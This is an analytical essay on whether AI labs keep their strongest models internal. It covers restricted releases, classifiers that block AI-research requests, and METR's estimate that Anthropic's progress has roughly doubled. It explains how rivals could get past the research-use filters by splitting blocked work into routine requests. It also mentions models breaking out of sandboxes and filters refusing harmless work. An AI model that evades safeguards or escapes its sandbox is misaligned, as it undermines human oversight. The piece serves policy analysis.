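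| Knowledge work (Remote Labor Index) | 21.3% | 41.3% |

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. AI research involves many such tasks. If Anthropic had sold Opus 5.5 and kept Fable 5.2 for internal use, most customers would hardly have noticed, while its own researchers would have had a large advantage.

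A lab could release only smaller versions of its best model without saying so. A reply to *Model access for third-parties* suggests that labs might keep improving their public models through further training and distillation while never selling the largest model from their newest pre-training run. Customers would see a better and cheaper product every few months but could not tell how far it trailed the internal one. Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger unreleased models in November, so Fable 5.2 and Astra may be cheaper versions of those models.

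### Selected customers

Anthropic's paired models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are an example of partial release. When Fable users ask for attack code or penetration testing (a practice attack on a computer system), an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 5 answers most of their biology research requests. Organisations that do this work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

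The two versions differ greatly in the restricted fields but hardly at all elsewhere. In a test using 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On the scientific research benchmark above, Mythos scored 75.3%, less than one point above Fable.

Access has widened since June, when only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use the model indirectly, through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. These customers get Mythos's findings without needing verification, but they can't use the model for anything else.

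Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic earns no premium on the restricted version. It benefits from restricting Mythos because it can then sell Fable to everyone else. Fable's filters also block some honest customers' work. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research after the summer's updates to its filters. By the company's count, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

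This kind of limited access does little for a lab's research lead. Anthropic gives its models' full abilities to security firms and biologists, who are not its competitors, and has reduced the number of blocks with each version. The restrictions look much more like an attempt to prevent attacks than to keep a tool for Anthropic's own use.

### High prices and usage limits

A model can be on sale to the public and still cost too much for most people to use as its developer does. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of the model that each do part of a job. If a thousand subagents each write a million tokens, a customer pays $40,000 for the output, or $80,000 in the faster mode. Anthropic earns nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on serving, so the same job might cost the company about $6,000 to run for its own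 staff. But when there aren't enough chips to meet customer demand, an internal job can displace a sale, which brings its real cost closer to the list price.

Labs also limit access to their best models by subscription tier. Google offers Gemini 4 Carbon in its app only to AI Ultra subscribers, though any developer can pay to use it through the API.

*Model access for third-parties* predicted that the best models would become more expensive as demand for chips grew. Anthropic's prices have since fallen. Fable 5 went on sale in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about half the price of Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company made it 75% cheaper for the model to reread text it has already processed. This lowers the cost of long-running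 agents, which reread their earlier work many times. In November, Anthropic cut the standard price by a further fifth.

High prices also do little to protect a lead over rivals. A competing lab can easily spend $40,000 on an experiment, but a university group usually can't.

### Blocking AI research

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists building pre-training software, building systems that spread training across many chips, and designing AI chips as examples of the AI work the company wanted to block. Anthropic said the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

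In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails with a stated reason, unless the customer has chosen to let another model answer.

Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It says it is uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted classifiers to stop the people most willing to break those terms.

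The commercial motive is hard to separate from the safety motive, because the same block serves both. The system card's heading for the measures is "competitive use safeguards". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considers the block legitimate whichever motive is stronger, and suspects that both played a part. Anthropic introduced the block while judging that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so a lab may start protecting research ability well before its models can do research alone.

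Anthropic originally made the block invisible. According to Fortune (2026), the model would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden limit is harder to get around, since a user who doesn't notice it has no reason to rephrase the request. But an honest researcher whose experiment failed could not tell whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the model's help.

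The policy drew angry criticism. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and reports fears that it would hold back academic research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert had accepted the biology and cybersecurity filters as consistent with Anthropic's views. Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the block visible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

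One outside safety researcher wrote in a reply to *Model access for third-parties* that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the AI research classifiers. Another, from METR, said that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure AI research skill. A third couldn't recall any programme for lifting the AI research block, although Anthropic had one for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2's product page still lists programmes only for cybersecurity and life sciences. A safety group that wants help with blocked AI work therefore has to negotiate its own exception.

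### From blocking requests to limiting the model

Anthropic went further with the 5.2 models. Help Net Security reports that during training the company limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, including improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips. Anthropic says the model is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in these areas and that the limits did not affect agentic coding.

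A classifier blocks customers from using an ability that the model still has, so Anthropic can lift the classifier for people it trusts. A limit applied in training is part of the model, so Mythos 5.2 has it too, and it remains for customers who pass a verification programme.

If Anthropic's staff use the same model, the company has given up some research help. If it kept another version without the limit, its staff have an ability that no customer can buy. Outsiders can test whether Fable 5.2 matches Opus 5.5 at these tasks, but they need access to Anthropic's internal models to find out which version its staff use.

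It is less clear whether the original classifier still runs. Fable 5.2's product page mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 introduces the safeguards with examples from biology and cybersecurity. The AI research block's absence from the product page is weak evidence that Anthropic removed it, because the company also left it out of its June launch post, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out. The training limit is good evidence that Anthropic still wants to keep some research ability from its customers.

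### A cheap way to keep research ability internal

Blocking research requests costs a lab very little compared with withholding a model. If Anthropic's 0.03% estimate applied to all its sales, the blocked requests would have been worth about $5 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $10 million over six months. A six-month hold cost the invented lab of similar size about $17 billion, assuming flat revenue. Blocking could cost several times more than $10 million, since AI developers may spend more than average and some annoyed customers may leave, but the total would still be tiny by comparison.

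The strongest reason for withholding a model is the fear of helping rivals. Effectively blocking the model's use for frontier AI research would remove most of that fear and barely reduce revenue. AI Futures Notes makes a similar point about policy, suggesting that such blocks might reduce the main harm of public release.

If a lab sold every model on the day its staff got it, but with the research ability removed, the release delay would be zero and most public benchmarks would show no capability gap. The uplift gap in AI research could still grow with every generation, so release dates would be almost useless for measuring it. Anthropic's public sale of Fable 5.2 is also weaker evidence that the company doesn't fear rivals using its models, because the company had already limited some of the skills a rival would want.

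### How the blocks fail

Classifiers block some work that they should allow. Anthropic says it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. In a reply to *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Fable blocked ordinary strategy work "reasonably often", including document reviews. Another user was blocked when asking about a Forethought article on the human brain, and suspected that anything related to recursive self-improvement triggered the block. Others thought the biology filter was responsible. These reports show that Fable's filters blocked harmless work, but they are weak evidence about the AI research filter.

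Rivals can also describe blocked work in other terms. Requests to speed up a slow program or repair a data pipeline are routine, whatever model the data will train. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for running ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes) and for steadily improving machine learning scores. A rival could split a forbidden project into many such requests. Anthropic has safeguards that look for patterns of misuse across requests, but a competitor's ordinary experiments may look much like those of a university or a bank.

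More importantly, the blocks don't restrict coding. METR found that much of what Anthropic's researchers gain from AI comes from using it as an assistant, and a rival's engineers can buy access to Fable 5.2, which is a very good coding assistant. The blocks may therefore protect only a small part of the current research advantage. They would protect more if models became useful mainly for choosing experiments and designing new architectures, and if Anthropic could still limit those skills without making the model worse at coding.

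Finally, OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so Anthropic can deny them only the advantage its model has over theirs. Developers without such models depend more on Claude, and some of them train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. A block on research use matters most when the lab imposing it is far ahead, because its competitors then have no good substitute.

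## How much automation has sped up AI research so far

The argument that labs will keep their best models internal holds only if those models greatly speed up research. Most public evidence about this speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Sceptics question the size of the speed-up and doubt that benchmark scores are a good guide to research as a whole.

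### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

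According to passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for internal models, headcounts, the computing power used for training, records of algorithmic efficiency gains, and its spending on running AI agents. It refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

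METR disclosed several problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might give it less access in future if it criticised their redactions.

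METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic cut the evidence METR had found most informative, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

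Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

### Benchmark scores since October 2025

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, at that pace, the models gained as much in a year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

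The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's decisions about which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. However, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at around twice the old rate.

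The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its progress, which would make the later improvement look bigger than it was. On the other hand, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

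The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the scores could reflect a single jump instead of a faster pace. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. As a hypothetical example, if a lab normally gains 12 points a year and a bigger run adds 6 points once, its progress that year appears to be 1.5 times as fast, but the next year it gains 12 points again. Ord calculates that the speed-up is only about 1.4 times after allowing for Mythos.

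| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | AECI, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) | AECI, with unreleased models |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1–2.9× | AECI |
| METR, all developers | 1.4× | AECI, with other developers' models |
| Ord | 1.4× | AECI, with Mythos as a one-off jump |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2× (1.3–3×) | AECI and evidence that Anthropic redacted |

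METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the scores are only the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, though its team was not unanimous. This is a fair reply to Ord, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check that evidence.

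### What the unreleased models change

When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model, it estimated that its progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, to put internal and public models on one timeline.

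The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The unreleased models are more useful for judging whether there was a one-off jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress. Thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

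Outsiders therefore learn about an acceleration late, because they can't see the newest models, which are the ones that would reveal it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either.

METR's overall estimate also describes stronger models than customers can buy. It refers to Model 4, the last of the three unreleased models, which finished training in September or October, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR assessed an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, which fits with the company limiting some research skills in its 5.2 models.

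The three unreleased models can't have caused most of the acceleration, although The Indian Express credits them with it. The acceleration began in October 2025, and the first of the three finished training in July 2026. For much of that year, Anthropic's staff were working with models that customers already had or would soon get.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor its own AI development closely. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

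The private version of the report gave a less certain estimate. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

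METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but thezvi thinks no one can say that with confidence after METR's report. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic now says in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

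McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report, covering where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included separate speed-up figures for each stage of building a model, which METR could not give.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

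The timing is some evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. She also argues that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

Progress has sped up before without much automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and reasoning models seem to have driven it. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and labs began selling them in late 2024. Because a new training method can speed up a whole industry for a while, timing alone can't establish that automation caused the speedup in late 2025.

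If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making its progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the total speedup is instead 1.3 or 3 times, the ends of METR's range, and AI's share is still 80%, that figure becomes about 1.2 or 2.1.

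### Why twelve times faster can mean twice as fast

Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji reactions. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 was about half that. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

METR had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It said that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026). METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble judging how much AI speeds them up.

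Even if the staff are right, the company as a whole can speed up much less than individuals do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the time it takes to develop a better model is spent on work that AI speeds up 12 times, such as writing code, and the other half on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. Development then takes 54% as long as before, so the company moves about 1.8 times as fast.

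In this example, a better model might also add little. A model that makes people six times as productive would make the company 1.7 times as fast. Doubling that productivity gain to 12 times would make the company only about 8% faster again, because most of the remaining time is waiting. To make a big difference, the newest model has to speed up more kinds of work.

The withholding argument depends on how much the newest model adds to what rivals can already use. METR's estimates cover all of Anthropic's use of AI, so they don't isolate the advantage of having the newest model. That advantage could be much smaller than a doubling. It could also be large if the new model can take over experiments that people used to run. Researchers told METR they saw early signs of this in parts of the training process.

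One Anthropic researcher said that people try far more ideas with AI, a gain that the example leaves out. They used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. If some of the extra ideas work, AI improves the research as well as speeding it up.

### Testing two models on the same job

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

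Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than the polls, because participants didn't have to guess how long the work would have taken with a different model. The experiment also compares two models with each other, which is closer to the comparison a lab faces when deciding whether to withhold a model. If a lab's staff had Fable 5 while customers still had Opus 4.6, the lab would have an uplift gap of 1.8 on this task.

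But the test covered only one task, and a favourable one, since participants could run the script, see how long it took and try again. It also counted only people's active time, so it doesn't show how much faster a lab that is short of chips would finish the work. METR published the result as a research note, which goes through less review than its full posts.

### Work that AI leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads, which roughly means carrying out a piece of work from start to finish while people supervise. By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so flaws in their judgement could affect the result.

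The increase is striking, but it doesn't show that a quarter of Anthropic's progress came from Claude. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Claude may be leading many smaller jobs while people still do the most important ones. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which is doubtful.

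OpenAI makes a more modest claim. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a model that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028.

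Labs also use AI on a much larger scale than most customers, which adds to the advantage of having better models. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, gives a loose estimate that labs use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. The gap would be much smaller for a large company that uses AI heavily than for an ordinary subscriber.

### Beyond tasks that can be graded

METR's benchmark estimates all cover "well-specified tasks", which Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR said that it could be overstating the acceleration if "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, haven't sped up as much. Much of AI research is messy. A program can check whether code runs or a model's score went up, but there is no set answer to grade against when a researcher chooses which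 experiment to run or decides whether a surprising result is real.

Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that benchmarks exaggerate. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. It uses task horizons, the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend predicted.

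Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but it is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published as much detail, and progress can fall well short of a very steep forecast and still have sped up. Staff also choose which tasks to give the models, so the measured horizon depends on their habits as well as on the models' ability.

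Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores haven't risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. Models also already get almost everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so further improvement barely shows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports the same problem with the public models that METR tests.

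METR thinks the speed-up could grow. It saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR worried about or why it stopped worrying about them.

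## What a faster pace does to a fixed release delay

Customers can fall further behind a lab's staff even if the lab never becomes more secretive, as with the invented developer in the first section. A simple formula gives the size of the gap and how much sooner the lab would have to release its models to keep the gap from growing.

### Pace multiplied by delay

Let r be the pace at which a lab's best model improves and L the release delay. The best public model is about as good as the best internal model was L months ago, so the capability gap is whatever the lab has gained since then:

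gap = r × L

If the pace of progress doubles, a lab has to halve its release delay to keep the gap the same. METR's figure for Anthropic is 1.9 times the old pace. At that pace, a lab would have to cut a six-month delay to a little over three months.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index (ECI) before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The table shows how many points the best models would gain during each delay at those two rates and at double the later rate.

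| Pace | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 2 points | 4 points |
| 15 points a year | 3.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 points a year | 7.5 points | 15 points |

On Epoch AI's scores, Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) is 7.5 points from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and roughly 15 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

When the pace changes, the gap is the total progress over the last L months, which is the integral of r over that time:

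G(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, with s running from t − L to t

Suppose the delay is six months and the pace jumps from 15 to 30 points a year on 1 January. The gap is 7.5 points that day. By 1 April it is 11.25 points, because the last six months include three at the old pace and three at the new one. By 1 July it is 15 points. Until then, public models keep improving at the old pace because the lab built them before the jump, so the speed-up starts to appear in public models only once the gap has doubled.

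A steady public trend is therefore weak evidence about a lab's latest internal pace. Epoch AI finds that the best public models gained a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. That trend also combines all companies, while a lab's gap depends on its own pace. Anthropic's best public score rose from 146.9 in September 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. Part of that was catching up, since Anthropic started three points behind OpenAI. But at that pace, a six-month delay means a gap of 11 points instead of 7.

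Labs release models in steps, so the formula gives the average gap. If a lab finishes a model every four months, each five points better than the last, and releases each one after two months, the public is five points behind the lab's staff half the time and level with them the other half. The average gap is 2.5 points, or two months of progress at 15 points a year.

Data on open-weight models allow a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. The lag was four months if catching up means no longer being significantly worse, and six months if it means scoring strictly higher. At 14 or 15 points a year, those lags correspond to about 5 and 7 points, close to the measured 8. So the formula works fairly well if the delay means the time until outsiders have something just as good.

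### The same delay in task length

The length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, so it makes sense to express a gap in task length as a ratio. If task length doubles every D months and the release delay is L months, the best internal model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best public one.

METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The table uses doubling times of seven months, a slightly cautious four months, and two months.

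| Task length doubles every | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 4 months | 1.7 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 2 months | 2.8 times as long | 8 times as long |

Suppose the best public model can do tasks that take a person 10 hours. With a six-month release delay and a four-month doubling time, the internal model can do 28-hour tasks. With a two-month doubling time, it can do 80-hour tasks, or two weeks of full-time work. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio of internal to public task length, and the lab would have to halve the delay to restore the original ratio.

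Index points and task length can measure the same progress. If a lab's models gain 15 points a year while their task length doubles three times, each five-point gain corresponds to one doubling. When the gap between the internal and public models grows from 7.5 to 15 points, it only doubles on the index, but the internal model's task length goes from 2.8 to 8 times the public model's.

### What the delay does to speed of work

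The largest figures for the uplift gap come from *Model access for third-parties*. It uses forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research, taken from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It calculates the uplift gap by dividing each forecast speedup by the speedup from models three and six months older.

| Date | Newest model | 3 months older | 6 months older | Gap, 3-month delay | Gap, 6-month delay |
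|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 | 189 |

The newest model in the first row can automate coding, the one in the second outperforms top human experts, and the one in the third is a superintelligence. The author put question marks beside the older models' figures for June 2028.

The gap grows in this forecast because uplift doubles faster and faster, from about every six months in mid-2028 to about every three weeks in spring 2029. If uplift kept doubling every six months, the gap from a three-month delay would stay at a factor of 1.4, however large uplift became.

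The author expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders such as safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and grantmakers, because AI will speed up their work less than it speeds up software research. If the newest model made a grantmaker 3 times as fast and an older one made them 2.5 times as fast, the gap for that grantmaker would be 1.2 (3 divided by 2.5), whatever it was for programmers.

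The forecast also assumes an explosive speed-up that may never happen, and the speed-ups estimated for 2026 are far smaller. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering at AI companies was about 1.4 times as fast as without AI at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* later gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.75. On these estimates, insiders would have been about 1.1 times, then about 1.25 times, as fast as outsiders still working as engineers did in January. These ratios overstate the effect of the models, because some of the gain came from better tools and from people learning to use them.

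Kwa's estimate is higher. It implies that Anthropic's researchers were already more than twice as productive by the second quarter of 2026, which would put the company well on the way to the table's 2.8× about two years early. But Kwa estimated researchers' output, and software research as a whole could speed up less.

METR's pilot experiment links points to speed more directly. It found a 1.8-fold speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which are 7.5 points apart, the same gap a six-month delay would leave at 15 points a year. This is some evidence that a gap of this size can matter a lot in AI research, but one task isn't enough to establish how much uplift each point adds.

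### Whether the delay would stay the same

AI can speed up a lab's own release work, such as testing, safeguards and product work, but it does little to shorten government reviews or trials with outside partners.

Suppose a six-month delay consists of three months of the lab's own release work and three months of these outside steps. The lab doubles its pace of progress from 15 to 30 points a year and also does its own release work twice as fast. The delay falls to 4.5 months, but the gap grows from 7.5 points to 11.25. Even if AI did all the lab's release work instantly, the gap would only return to 7.5 points. Any faster progress would then widen it, because the lab would have no release work of its own left to speed up.

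The same arithmetic applies to the government review of up to 30 days in the White House's June order. Thirty days of progress is about 1.25 points at 15 points a year and 2.5 points at double that pace. At ten times that pace, if labs ever reached it, the figure would be about 12.5 points. A review period that sets outsiders back very little in 2026 could therefore leave them far behind later, even if the rule stays the same.

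*Model access for third-parties* expects delays to get longer overall, because governments will play a bigger part in release decisions and move slowly, and because stronger models will need more vetting and safeguards. Labs will want revenue and can speed up their own tests, but it expects these effects to be weaker. This is one person's guess, made in June 2026 while the government was restricting new models, but the point about outside reviews is hard to dismiss.

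A delay widens the gap only if staff keep using the model while outsiders wait. AI Futures Notes points out that the June export restrictions on Fable 5 may have held up internal use as well as public use. A hold that stopped everyone equally would slow progress without putting outsiders further behind. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days before internal research use could narrow the gap. If the lab did its release work during a full 90-day wait, outsiders would get the model about three months after the lab's researchers started using it instead of six, halving the gap for AI research.

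If a lab stopped releasing better models, the delay would grow by a month every month. *Model access for third-parties* says it is more likely than not that labs won't widely release superhuman AI researchers until they have built superintelligence. If so, the real uplift gaps would be larger than those in the table, because the table assumes outsiders get each model after three or six months.

### Whether the pace would hold

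Faster research could run short of chips, data or good ideas. METR saw nothing likely to stop progress within a year, but wasn't confident about this. An Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind looked at the computing power, electricity and data needed to keep AI progress on its existing trend until 2030, and found that the likely bottlenecks could probably be overcome. However, a lab could have enough of everything to stay on that trend but not enough to progress twice as fast.

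If the supply of chips grew more slowly, progress would slow but probably not stop. Epoch AI estimates that better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Labs could keep making some of those improvements with the chips they had, though they also need chips to test new ideas.

A slowdown would narrow the gap without any change in release policy. If the pace fell from 30 points a year back to 15, the gap from a six-month delay would shrink from 15 points to 7.5 over the following six months. The gap would also narrow if Claude Mythos was a one-off jump, as Ord suggests. A 6-point jump widens the gap by 6 points only until the model is released to the public, while a lasting speed-up brings the wider gap back with each new model.

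### When the gap grows, stays level or shrinks

The capability gap grows if the pace rises by a larger factor than the delay falls. These examples all start from a pace of 15 points a year and a six-month delay.

| New pace | New delay | Gap | Change from 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points a year | 8 months | 20 points | Grows |
| 30 points a year | 6 months | 15 points | Grows |
| 30 points a year | 4 months | 10 points | Grows, although the lab releases sooner |
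| 30 points a year | 3 months | 7.5 points | Stays level |
| 30 points a year | 2 months | 5 points | Shrinks |
| 10 points a year | 6 months | 5 points | Shrinks |
| 10 points a year | 12 months | 10 points | Grows, although progress slows |

With a fixed delay, the uplift gap grows if the doubling time of uplift gets shorter, stays level if it is constant, and shrinks if it gets longer. The capability gap and the uplift gap can therefore move in opposite directions. An analyst who has to read and check everything a model writes may gain little from a much better model, because reading and checking already take most of the day.

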